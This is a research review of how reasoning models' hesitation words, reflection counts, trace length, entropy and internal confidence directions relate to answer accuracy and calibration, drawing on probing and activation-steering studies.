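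Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, tested several cues in the trace, including its length, as predictors of whether an answer is right. They used two models and two datasets, and the models scored below 10% on one of the datasets. Devic and colleagues found length to be a much stronger predictor than those results suggested, and point to the narrower range of Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' evaluation. Both groups agree that length predicts little when accuracy is very low. Asking models how confident they are doesn't solve this problem, since Vanhoyweghen and colleagues note that models report high confidence even on benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, where they usually fail.

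### Predictors that need access to the model

Scores computed from a model's token probabilities or activations can predict error somewhat better than scores based on the text. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked uncertainty token by token through each trace. They applied three measures of uncertainty to both the next token and the eventual answer, which gave six curves per trace. They summarized each curve by its average near the start, middle and end, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. They then trained a classifier on these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right.

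The best AUROC was 80.7, for Qwen 2.5 0.5B on GSM8K. The two models trained specifically for reasoning, Qwen 3 0.6B and a 1.5B distillation of DeepSeek-R1, reached 72.7 and 78.6 on the same benchmark. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, they reached 65.7 and 67.2, and two of the conventional models were close to chance. For Qwen 3 on GSM8K, the 30 numbers did no better than Self-Certainty, a simpler existing score that averages how far the model's token probabilities are from a uniform distribution.

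In almost all cases, uncertainty fell less during wrong traces than during right ones. Predicting correctness from only the first 300 tokens gave an AUROC of up to 80.1 on GSM8K. This could help stop bad attempts early, although 300 tokens may cover much of a conventional model's solution to a grade-school problem.

Braun and colleagues designed a score, the U-Lens, to capture more than length. They used words of doubt and certainty to find directions in the model's activations that correspond to uncertainty. The score is how closely the activations follow those directions at the end of the trace, multiplied by the trace's average token entropy. Its AUROC was 71.1 on all traces, compared with 68.6 for length, and fell by only 1.8 points when they compared traces of similar length.

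Among traces of similar length, the U-Lens also did as well on Gemma 4 traces with none of the 61 doubt words (68.6) as on all Gemma 4 traces (68.4). The model therefore contains some information about the risk of error even when its trace has none of these words, but a reader who has only the text cannot use that information.

### Why a good ranking is not a probability

Suppose that 60% of a model's wrong traces and 20% of its right ones contain eight or more reflections. If the model is right 90% of the time, 1,000 traces will include 100 wrong ones and 900 right ones. Eight or more reflections will appear in 60 of the wrong traces and 180 of the right ones, so a trace with that many reflections has a 25% chance of being wrong. If the model is right only half the time, 300 wrong traces and 100 right ones will have that many reflections, and the chance rises to 75%.

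| Overall accuracy | Risk of error with 8 or more reflections | Risk of error with fewer than 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 5% |
| 70% | 56% | 18% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |

The rule has an AUROC of 70 in every row, close to the real results for trace length, because AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones regardless of how many there are of each. Eight or more reflections always triple the odds of error, because 60% is three times 20%, but the resulting chance of error depends on the model's accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the odds of error rise from 1:9 to 1:3, so an answer with eight or more reflections is still probably right. At 50% accuracy, they rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and even an answer with fewer than eight reflections is wrong a third of the time.

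A model can also be well calibrated when its confidence is useless for ranking answers by how likely they are to be right. Devic and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 70% of the time. If it assigns 70% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. If it instead assigns 60% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one, its confidence separates them perfectly, but its average calibration error, the gap between confidence and actual accuracy, is 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

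Skywork-OR1-32B showed a similar pattern on MediQ, a set of diagnosis questions. When the model chose a phrase to express its confidence, most of its choices were close to its overall accuracy. The calibration error was very low, but the AUROC was only 62.7. When it gave a number instead, its confidence varied more, the calibration error rose and the AUROC improved to 70.9.

Overall accuracy also appears to affect calibration error in real data. One model in the study had a calibration error of 0.15 on TriviaQA and 0.33 on NonambigQA, and Devic and colleagues attribute the difference entirely to the model's accuracy on the two datasets.

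In practice, the shares of 60% and 20% would vary from task to task. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's figures for Qwen3-8B show that treating every trace over 5,000 words as suspect would flag more than half of the model's right answers on AIME 2024 but miss more than half of its wrong ones on GPQA-Diamond. A cut-off based on the number of reflections would probably have the same problem, since marker counts are also higher on harder benchmarks.

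### Stated confidence as an alternative

Verbalised confidence is already in the form of a probability, unlike a count of reflections. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) tested six reasoning models on six datasets and found them better calibrated than their conventional counterparts in 33 of 36 settings. The reasoning models' calibration improved as the trace went on, while the conventional models' did not. The reasoning models became significantly less well calibrated when the researchers removed passages where the model backtracked or explored alternatives. Conventional models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason in this way.

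Reflection may therefore give the model a better basis for its stated confidence, a benefit that a count can't capture. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) similarly concludes that self-reported confidence is trustworthy only after the model has explicitly explored the possible answers.

A reasoning model can be better calibrated than a conventional model and still be poorly calibrated. When Devic and colleagues asked Skywork-OR1-32B to state its confidence as any whole number from 0 to 100, it gave only multiples of five, mostly above 60, with 85 and 95 especially common. Yoon and colleagues found that three of their models rarely assessed their confidence within the trace, even when instructed to, and had to force them to do so.

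### What a calibrated reading would need

To turn a count of reflections into a probability of error, someone would have to collect traces from one model on one kind of task, grade the answers, and fit a curve from the count to the observed error rate. They would then need to test the curve on new questions, because held-out traces from questions already used in the fit would not test it on a different mix of easy and hard questions. A new version of the model would need a new curve, since retraining can change how much a model reflects without changing its answers.

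Devic and colleagues suggest using isotonic regression to calibrate scores such as trace length. It fits the best curve that never reverses direction, so a longer trace never gets a lower estimated risk than a shorter one. They expect this to remove the calibration error and leave the ranking almost unchanged, but they do not test it. Their expectation is also reasonable only for questions like those used to fit the curve.

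Fitting the curve would take a fair amount of data. In the example with 90% accuracy, 1,000 graded traces include 240 with eight or more reflections, enough to estimate the 25% risk to within about 5.5 percentage points. A narrower range of counts with only 40 traces would leave a margin of about 13 points. For a new task with a different overall accuracy, a reader who knew that accuracy could correct the curve by adjusting the odds, provided that many reflections were as common as before among right traces and among wrong ones.

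No published study seems to have fitted such a curve for visible reflections and tested its probabilities on new questions. Grünefeld and colleagues came close by fitting a classifier for each model and dataset and testing it on held-out traces. But they used token-level uncertainty rather than reflections and reported only AUROC, so it isn't known whether the classifier's probabilities were accurate. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi used visible backtracking and tested their filters on new problems, but the filters only decide whether to keep a trace. Braun and colleagues say their score is not a calibrated safety detector.

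## Do models hesitate where their own probabilities show uncertainty?

A model can be confidently wrong, because its uncertainty depends on how it spreads probability over what it might write, while whether its answer is wrong depends on the question. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes a geometry question that leaves out information needed to solve it. Two versions of a model assumed a standard setup, fixed a radius and calculated an answer, with little uncertainty over many of the tokens that relied on these assumptions. A version trained with the paper's method declined to answer, and its uncertainty was concentrated on the words about the missing information. A model can also hesitate over a correct answer, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it counted three Rs in "strawberry" and kept doubting the result.

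### Uncertainty about a word and about an answer

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If *p*(*v*) is the probability the model gives to *v* as its next token, the entropy at that point is −Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*), summed over all tokens. It is 0 bits when one token is certain and 1 bit when two tokens each have probability 1/2. The entropy at a single token is different from the average over a whole trace and from the entropy of the answer the model would give if it had to stop, and researchers use all three.

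Suppose a model has worked out an answer of 12 and would give it every time if forced to answer. Its next sentence has a 30% chance each of starting with "Wait", "But" or "Hmm", and a 10% chance of starting with "So". The entropy at that token is about 1.9 bits, although the model has no uncertainty about its answer and a 90% chance of reconsidering it. A few lines earlier, the model was writing out a formula it only half remembered. Each symbol was almost fully predictable from the preceding text, so the token entropy was close to zero. But if forced to answer at that point, the model would have given 12 half the time and 18 the other half, which is 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer.

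For this reason, high entropy at a hesitant word shows that the model could easily have written something else there, but not that it doubted its answer. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) selected the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each trace, and "maybe", "perhaps", "seems", "wait", "check" and "hold" were among the most frequent. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, also found high entropy at "Wait" and "Alternatively". *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews this literature and finds no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks in the reasoning or the model's uncertainty.

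Token entropy may not distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found that it fell at similar rates in both for two conventional Qwen models on AIME 2024. But *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) found that Qwen and Llama models were more certain in right traces than in wrong ones from the earliest steps, and Grünefeld and colleagues found that uncertainty fell less in wrong traces. Both differences may partly reflect how hard the questions were.

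### Average entropy and changes of plan

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested whether models change their plans more often when they are uncertain. They averaged token entropy over each of Qwen2.5-1.5B's traces and related it to reasoning shifts, with a separate baseline for each problem. An increase of one standard deviation in average entropy multiplied the odds of a shift by 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 1.02. Uncertain traces therefore had somewhat fewer shifts, if there was any relationship at all.

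The three tasks gave opposite results, which isn't visible in the combined figure. The table's last column applies each odds ratio to the average share of traces with a shift.

| Task | Odds ratio | Average share with a shift | Share at one standard deviation more entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 2.05 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Rush Hour | 1.19 | 14.3% | 16.6% |
| Mathematics | 0.58 | 2.6% | 1.6% |

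d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro suggest that high entropy in mathematics often comes from rambling exploration rather than a definite change of plan. Temperature may also explain part of the pattern, because the regression did not hold it constant. At the highest temperature, shifts were twice as common as on average for crosswords (2.4% compared with 1.2%) but less common in mathematics (2.2% compared with 2.6%). If traces at high temperature also have higher entropy, this alone would push the two odds ratios in opposite directions. It would not explain the result for Rush Hour, where shifts were also rarer at the highest temperature.

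The mathematics result does not rule out high entropy at "wait", because one token hardly affects a trace's average. If a 500-token trace has an average entropy of 0.5 bits, adding one token with an entropy of 3 bits raises the average by only about 0.005 bits.

Average entropy could be more informative about hesitation in traces that contain a lot of it. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to total entropy, while a few transition words contributed most of it. It therefore treats average entropy as a rough measure of how often these words occur. But a transition word can introduce an ordinary next step, so average entropy can rise with the number of transition words without the model changing its plan more often. Most of the mathematics traces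 in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study contained no shift.

Entropy doesn't always coincide with hesitant words, even when it is measured locally. The system in *Think Less, Know More* (2026) retrieves outside knowledge when the model seems to hesitate. It did so about seven times per trace when triggered by reflection words, compared with three times when triggered by local entropy. Accuracy was about the same, at 81.5% and 82.2% respectively. The number of entropy triggers depends on the threshold, but many of the reflection words probably came at points where local entropy wasn't unusually high.

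### Spontaneous and forced reconsideration

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested whether a change of plan, or shift, is more useful when the model is uncertain. They split the traces on each task into the 20% with the highest average entropy and the other 80%. In mathematics, traces with a shift were 22.9 points less accurate than traces without one in the low-entropy group, and 7.4 points less accurate in the high-entropy group. The high-entropy difference was not statistically significant after they controlled for the problem, so it is not good evidence that shifts do harm there. But there was no sign of a benefit. On crosswords, the high-entropy difference was close to zero. The crossword results deserve little weight, because the paper reports the overall crossword difference as −6.2 points in this analysis and +10.5 in another with the same number of traces.

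The results were better when the researchers forced the model to reconsider. After it had answered each problem once, they prompted it again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% in mathematics and by less than half a percentage point on crosswords, and it stayed near zero on Rush Hour. The gains were larger when the first answer had high entropy.

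In mathematics, the second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones, about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 70% accuracy would lose about nine percentage points. The rates would probably differ for a stronger model, but the result doesn't justify making every model reconsider every answer.

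Sampling another answer would not by itself raise average accuracy, so the cue must have had some effect. That effect may come from the cue's instruction to work step by step, which can help on its own, rather than from doubt.

Spontaneous shifts could still be useful despite the contrast with forced reconsideration. The researchers forced a second attempt on every problem, whereas the model probably shifts on its own mainly when an attempt is going badly. A shift could improve such an attempt and still leave it less likely to succeed than one that never ran into trouble. The gains at high entropy may be larger simply because uncertain first answers are more often wrong, which leaves more to correct.

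### The same word before and after the answer settles

To relate hesitation to the answer, researchers need to know what the model would answer at each point in its trace. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut traces off partway, prompted the model to answer from the unfinished reasoning, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer. For an answer with several digits, they multiplied the probability of each digit given the ones before it. For example, if a model gives "4" an 80% probability as the first digit and then "9" a 90% probability as the second, the probability of 49 is 72%.

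In traces that reached the right answer, this probability usually rose in a sudden jump. Hwang and colleagues located the jump at the point where the average probability increased most from the four preceding steps to the four following ones. They call a "wait" before the jump a rethink and one after it a recall. A rethink typically introduces an alternative or extends the current line of thought, while a recall usually introduces a check of a result the model has already reached.

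*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) includes a trace by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that contains both kinds of hesitation. At token 103, the model writes "Wait" and returns to the wording of the problem. At token 575, it has a candidate answer but has not settled whether "simplified" applies to one fraction or both. At token 1,273, it writes "Wait" again, although it has already derived the answer, 49, and double-checked it.

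Hwang and colleagues compared two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. R1-32B, a distillation of DeepSeek-R1, learned from about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B learned from only about 1,000. s1.1-32B produced about 1.5 times as many rethinks, but a rethink by R1-32B was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80% in the probability of the right answer within the next 384 tokens. The two models produced similar numbers of recalls. The same word can therefore be a much better sign of imminent progress in one model than in another. Hwang and colleagues note that their analysis is correlational, so it doesn't show that the rethinks caused the rises.

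A model can also give the right answer a low probability without being uncertain. Before the jump, it might spread probability over several answers or put 95% on a wrong one. The measure doesn't distinguish these cases, and the next "wait" would count as a rethink in both. The method requires the correct answer and the complete trace, so a reader who doesn't know the answer can't use it to tell which kind of "wait" they are seeing.

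*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found a similar ambiguity in three other models on mathematics and science questions. It divided each trace at the point where the model settles on its answer and counted sentences with a marker among their first three words. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after that point. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* that three 32-billion-parameter models state an answer about eight times per trace on average, but about 87% of their traces contain only one distinct answer.

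Hesitation still seems to carry some information about a whole trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to identify the answer each model favored at each point. The models backtracked or appeared to have insights almost only in responses where the probes also showed large changes in belief. This is compatible with the other results if hesitation is more common in traces where the model changes its mind but much of it comes before or after the change.

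Hesitant words also track the confidence that models state. In Hwang and colleagues' data, R1-32B gave "Wait" an average probability of 15.4% at the start of a paragraph in correct traces and 25.8% in wrong ones. Hwang and colleagues then subtracted the total probability of words associated with wrong answers, such as "wait" and "alternatively", from that of words associated with right answers, such as "therefore". The correlation between this difference and the model's stated confidence was 0.99. But the rank correlation is exactly 1 for two of the four models, which suggests that the figures compare averages for a few confidence levels rather than individual traces. With confidence computed from the token probabilities of each trace, the correlation for R1-32B was 0.58. That figure is partly circular, because both measures include the model's probabilities for hesitant words.

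### Signs of backtracking in hidden states

If a model's internal state determines when it backtracks, its activations should predict backtracking better than its text does. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* (2026) tested this. An automated procedure labeled 3% to 10% of passages as backtracking, and these passages were strongly clustered, consistent with the bursts that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found. Surface features of the text predicted backtracking with an AUROC of up to 0.80. Probes on the model's activations did better, both at detecting backtracking in the current passage and at predicting that it would begin in the next.

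At best, the probes caught 47% of backtracking passages while raising false alarms on 5% of the others, so they clearly detect something about the model's state. But if 50 of 1,000 passages were backtracks, two-thirds of the alarms would be false (about 48 of 72).

*Backtracking is Decorative* (2026) also reports that the decision to change course comes before the interrupting word. This can be true even when entropy at that word is high. In the invented example above, the model had a 90% chance of reconsidering, but that probability was spread across "Wait", "But" and "Hmm".

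It is less clear whether the state that precedes backtracking is uncertainty. Ward, Lin and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that makes the model backtrack, but their tests of whether the direction represents uncertainty were inconclusive. Cheng and colleagues started from a direction for verbalised confidence and found that it also affects the probability of backtracking, which is better evidence of a link. The probe in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) uses hidden states to estimate whether an intermediate answer is correct, and its probabilities are well calibrated. A model can therefore write "wait" even when its hidden states contain a usable estimate that its answer is right.

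### Doubt without a visible error

Kim and colleagues propose a reason why models might benefit from expressing doubt even when most of it is misplaced. They distinguish procedural steps, which advance the calculation, from "epistemic verbalization", where the model states uncertainty about its own reasoning. They call the way a model divides its text between the two "strategic information allocation". A calculation can go wrong without producing a contradiction, and a model that reacts only to contradictions will then continue to a wrong answer. Writing down doubt can prompt the model to check its work even when it hasn't found a contradiction.

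Researchers used GPT-5 to find and classify self-corrections in traces that reached the right answer. A reactive correction follows a clear sign of error, such as a count that comes out negative, while a proactive one follows only a doubt. In four reasoning models, 22% to 35% of self-corrections were proactive. Conventional models corrected themselves in fewer than 1% of responses, nearly always reactively.

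For a separate sample of 80 traces per reasoning model, GPT-5 judged whether the model was on a wrong path when it expressed doubt without a visible error. On average, it was in 24.4% of cases, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for the 7B distillation of DeepSeek-R1. Interpreting this figure requires the rate at points where the models express no doubt, which Kim and colleagues don't give. If that rate is 10%, doubt more than doubles the chance that the model is on a wrong path, but if it is also about 24%, doubt carries no information about errors.

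The mathematical part of the account assumes that a model starts with uncertainty *H*₀ about the answer, and that uncertainty below a threshold *η* no longer matters. At every step, the model has a probability of at least *ρ* of expressing doubt, and each expression of doubt lowers the uncertainty by at least *δ*. The expected number of steps to reach the threshold is then at most (*H*₀ − *η*)/(*ρδ*). For example, if the uncertainty starts at 3 bits, the threshold is 1 bit, and the model has a 2% chance per step of expressing doubt that removes 0.1 bits, the limit is 1,000 steps. Under these assumptions, occasional doubt is enough to bring the uncertainty down to the threshold, even if no contradiction ever appears.

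The proof assumes most of this conclusion, since it takes as given that doubt is informative and that uncertainty never rises at any step. Lower uncertainty also does not guarantee a right answer, because a model can become certain of a wrong one.

A model's hidden states affect what it writes next, and the probes described above can predict backtracking before it begins. Kim and colleagues' further claim that uncertainty has no influence on later text until the model writes it down is therefore too strong. Writing the doubt down may still make it easier for the model to act on.

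Their experiment with added doubts provides better support. They took wrong solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, cut them at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of their length, and had the model continue with or without a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" With a phrase, the models recovered the right answer in around 15% of failed solutions. Without one, recovery fell to almost zero at the 90% cut, so restarting alone doesn't explain the effect there. But all the solutions were already wrong, so the experiment can't show how often such a phrase makes a model abandon a right answer. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's mathematics test, forced reconsideration overturned about 23% of right answers.

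Kim and colleagues treat individual words only as rough indicators of doubt. "Wait" appeared in 73% of the phrases that introduced proactive corrections and "maybe" in 33%. When the researchers blocked nine such words in two distillations of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy dropped by around 10%, but the models sometimes used phrases such as "hold on" in their place. The choice of words also depends on training. Smaller distillations of DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps" far more often than larger ones on AIME 2024, but models fine-tuned on a dataset in which "perhaps" was rare mainly used "wait" instead.

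## What happens to reflection when the model's internal confidence is changed?

Hesitation and confidence can vary together without one causing the other, since a hard question may affect both. To test whether confidence itself affects reflection, researchers use activation steering to change it partway through a trace, then measure how much the model reflects. Yan and colleagues used the same technique in their experiments with a reflection direction.

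The direction is again a difference between two averages, for example of the activations at points where the model's stated confidence is high and at points where it is low. In a real model, each layer's activations are a list of several thousand numbers. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) at high confidence and (1, 2) at low confidence. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, −1). If the model's current activations are (2, 2), adding half the direction changes them to (3, 1.5), which is closer to the high-confidence average. The model then generates its next token from the altered activations, although its weights and the preceding text are unchanged.

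### One answer, stated many times

Cheng and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B, Olmo 3 32B Think and a 32B distillation of DeepSeek-R1. They first collected about 9,400 traces on three mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA-500) and two sets of multiple-choice questions on many subjects (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro), leaving out traces that never reached a final answer. A language model then marked the candidate answers. About 89% of its marks were correct in a sample that the researchers labeled themselves.

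Depending on the model, 84% to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, which appeared 5 to 9 times on average. Traces with two distinct answers contained 11 to 17 candidate answers, counting repeats. A second distinct answer requires only one more candidate, so models also seem to restate their answers more in traces where they change their minds.

Cheng and colleagues measured confidence by interrupting the trace after each candidate answer with an unfinished sentence, which the model would complete with a confidence rating from 0 to 9. They averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. This stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.15 with whether the model stopped at that answer, or 0.22 when they compared candidate answers within the same trace. Even a perfect predictor could not have exceeded about 0.6, because each trace has many candidate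 answers but only one final one. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, the correlations were lower, at 0.01 overall and 0.13 within the same trace.

### Raising and lowering confidence

Cheng and colleagues built a confidence direction from 100 candidate answers with high stated confidence and 100 with low. For comparison, they built a stopping direction from candidate answers that ended a trace and ones that did not. They added or subtracted each direction at the last token of a candidate answer and measured the probability that the next word was a backtracking word, such as "wait", "but" or "hmm". Without steering, a backtracking word follows 52% to 62% of non-final candidate answers and fewer than 2% of final ones.

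The table shows the changes in that probability, in percentage points, and in stated confidence, on the 0-to-9 scale. In each cell, the first figure is for subtracting the direction and the second is for adding it.

| Model | Direction | Backtracking probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | +36.1; −22.4 | −3.5; +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Stopping | +25.8; −29.8 | −0.5; +0.6 |
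| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | +42.3; −22.2 | −3.3; +1.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Stopping | +39.9; −24.2 | −0.6; +0.6 |
| R1 distillation, 32B | Confidence | +40.3; −34.1 | −5.2; +0.9 |
| R1 distillation, 32B | Stopping | +43.2; −38.2 | −0.3; +0.3 |

Although the confidence direction comes from the model's answers to a question about confidence, it changes backtracking about as much as the stopping direction does. The stopping direction, however, barely changes stated confidence. Adding the confidence direction also has a limited effect on stated confidence, but mainly because many ratings were already close to 9. These figures slightly overstate both directions' effects, since they come from the best of five versions, one fitted on each benchmark.

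The confidence and stopping directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, so there are at least two separate ways to change whether the model backtracks. The confidence direction plausibly acts on the model's assessment of its answer, while the stopping direction acts closer to the choice of the next word. Cheng and colleagues looked up which words each direction makes more likely in Olmo. "Flawless" and "questionable" were at opposite ends of the confidence direction, and words such as "However" and "But" were at one end of the stopping direction.

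Stated confidence tends to rise as a trace goes on, so the confidence direction might only separate late candidate answers from early ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore built another version of the direction from high- and low-confidence answers at similar positions in their traces. This version had 89% of the original's effect on backtracking, so position explains little of the result.

The visible text also affects when a trace ends. Cheng and colleagues took candidate answers that would normally be followed by doubt and added a sentence confidently repeating the answer. The share of traces that finished reasoning within 128 tokens rose by 16 points for Olmo, 27 for Qwen and 44 for the distilled model. These increases were larger than those from steering at a single token. A neutral sentence that only repeated the answer produced about 40% to 70% of the increase. Restating an answer may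 therefore help end a trace, whatever caused the restatement.

### What happens to the answers

To see how these changes affect a whole trace, Cheng and colleagues continued steering at every token after a candidate answer. In the table below, the columns for further candidate answers and further tokens show the average change when steering began at any candidate answer except the last. The accuracy column, in percentage points, also includes cases where steering began at the last one.

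| Model | Confidence | Further candidate answers | Further tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Raised | −6.2 | −1,906 | −0.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Lowered | +6.0 | +3,472 | +0.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Raised | −2.0 | −618 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Lowered | +4.9 | +2,183 | −0.7 |
| R1 distillation, 32B | Raised | −4.4 | −1,446 | 0.0 |
| R1 distillation, 32B | Lowered | +3.3 | +1,877 | −1.2 |

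Accuracy hardly changes, partly because Cheng and colleagues chose steering strengths that kept it nearly constant. When they doubled the steering strength used to lower Qwen's confidence, accuracy dropped by 41 points. At strengths like this, the text typically degenerates and reaches the token limit without a final answer.

At the chosen steering strengths, the additional reflection seldom affected whether the answer was right. Lowering Olmo's confidence changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, in about 14 of 500 cases, compared with 10 when the model was run again without steering.

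An average change near zero can also result from gains and losses that cancel out. Cheng and colleagues looked separately at candidate answers to questions on which the model had also reached a different answer, since it might realistically change these. The table combines their figures for the three models.

| Confidence | Wrong candidates that ended in a right answer | Right candidates that ended in a wrong answer |
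|---|---|---|
| Lowered | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| Unchanged | 16.3% | 8.9% |
| Raised | 13.0% | 6.9% |

With lower confidence, the models corrected more of their mistakes but also abandoned more right answers. The differences are only two or three points and are based on 40 to 68 candidate answers per model in each column, so some may be due to chance. If they are real, lower confidence would help on questions where most candidate answers are wrong and hurt where most are right.

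Raising confidence before the model has worked anything out is riskier. When Cheng and colleagues steered weakly from the first token, traces became 8% to 20% shorter, and Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. They suggest that the model became overconfident at early steps where backtracking would have been useful. When they started steering at token 5,000 instead, Olmo's accuracy was 79.2%, but traces were only 3% to 10% shorter.

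The AIME result is weak evidence by itself because the benchmark has only 30 questions and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5. The distilled model's accuracy on AIME was also lower with the delay (58.3%) than without it (60.8%), the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Two other results are stronger evidence of a real loss. Olmo's average accuracy over the five benchmarks fell by 2.3 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 4.3, and the distilled model lost between 2.1 and 7.8 points on OMEGA-500.

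### Is confidence the only trigger?

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) found a similar effect in Qwen3-8B with a direction that did not come from questions about confidence. The direction came from 300 artificial conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and a user scores each attempt +1 or −1. For paragraphs written once the model has discovered the rule, the direction is the average activation after the point where the paragraph first satisfies the rule, minus the average before it. It may partly encode position, since the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, but it also worked on a very different task.

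On AIME questions, traces with a backtracking phrase scored lower on this direction than traces without one, even at the same distance into the trace, and the score dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. Adding the direction reduced backtracking, and subtracting it increased backtracking. Adding it also made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether its solution would be correct and less likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it would be incorrect, so the direction does more than favor the word "yes".

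Studies that start from backtracking give less clear results. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark the backtracking sentences in 300 traces by an 8B distillation of DeepSeek-R1. They averaged the model's activations over a short window about a dozen tokens before each of these sentences, then subtracted the overall average to get a direction. Adding this direction to the activations made the model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The direction does not directly raise the probability of these words, so it probably represents something that comes before the choice of word.

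Ward and colleagues tested whether the direction represents uncertainty, but they describe the results as inconclusive. The direction was also a poor detector of backtracking. It was present through much of the text, including many places where no backtracking followed, and absent in some places where the model did backtrack. The researchers suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

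They also found that adding random noise to the activations made the model write "wait" somewhat more often. A model may therefore backtrack in response to almost any disturbance of its state, so increases in reflection after steering need cautious interpretation. But this can't explain why steering in the opposite direction reduced backtracking, as both Cheng and colleagues and Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey found.

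Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, also found more than one signal in the same distilled 8B model. They trained a separate network to break the model's activations down into 32,768 recurring patterns, called features, and estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the probability of "wait" as the next token. They studied the 50 features that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

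The features that made "wait" more likely mostly appeared around ordinary backtracking. Those that made it less likely were more varied, and included features linked to restarting from an earlier step, expressing uncertainty and wrapping up. The model can therefore still express doubt in other words when "wait" is less likely. Most of these descriptions come from steering the model on one problem, finding three primes that add up to 100, so they are better treated as examples than as a full list of what the features do.

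Troitskii and colleagues also steered four of the features on 100 MATH-500 problems, where the model's accuracy was 81% without steering. Accuracy was between 79% and 84% with the three features that lower the probability of "wait", which is no detectable change with so few problems. It fell to 61% with the feature that raises that probability. Each feature lengthened the typical response by 21% to 45%. The steering was strong, since the added vector was one and a half times as long as the model's own activations. In other tests, features that promote "wait" often made the model repeat the word endlessly, so the drop to 61% may come from garbled reasoning rather than doubt.

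### Driven by confidence, but useful?

*Backtracking is Decorative* seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that removing the internal signal behind backtracking roughly halves the rate of backtracking without changing the model's accuracy. The result covers several model families and both mathematical and non-mathematical reasoning.

The strength of this evidence depends on how small a change the tests could have detected, but the abstract gives no model names, number of problems or margin of error. The expected loss is small. In Kang and colleagues' data, everything after the first candidate answer added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy, so losing half of that benefit would lower accuracy by roughly one or two points. If a model is right 80% of the time, comparing 1,000 answers with the signal and 1,000 without it has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Reducing the margin to one point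 would take about 12,000 answers in each group, or somewhat fewer if both groups answer the same questions. "No change" could therefore mean that backtracking has no benefit or that the benefit is too small for the test to detect.

Yan and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of suppressing reflection depends on the model. On MATH-500, averaged over ten runs, suppression lowered accuracy by 3.8 points for the 8B Llama distillation and 2.2 points for the 14B Qwen distillation, but by only 0.3 points for QwQ-32B. Weaker models seem to benefit more from reflection, though these three also differ in training and architecture.

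*From Outcome to Representation* (2026) reports a small result in the other direction. It increased reflection in a 1.5B distillation of DeepSeek-R1, raising the average number of reflection words per response from 113.9 to 156.5, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.67% to 20%. That is six right answers out of 30 instead of five, so the gain could easily be chance.

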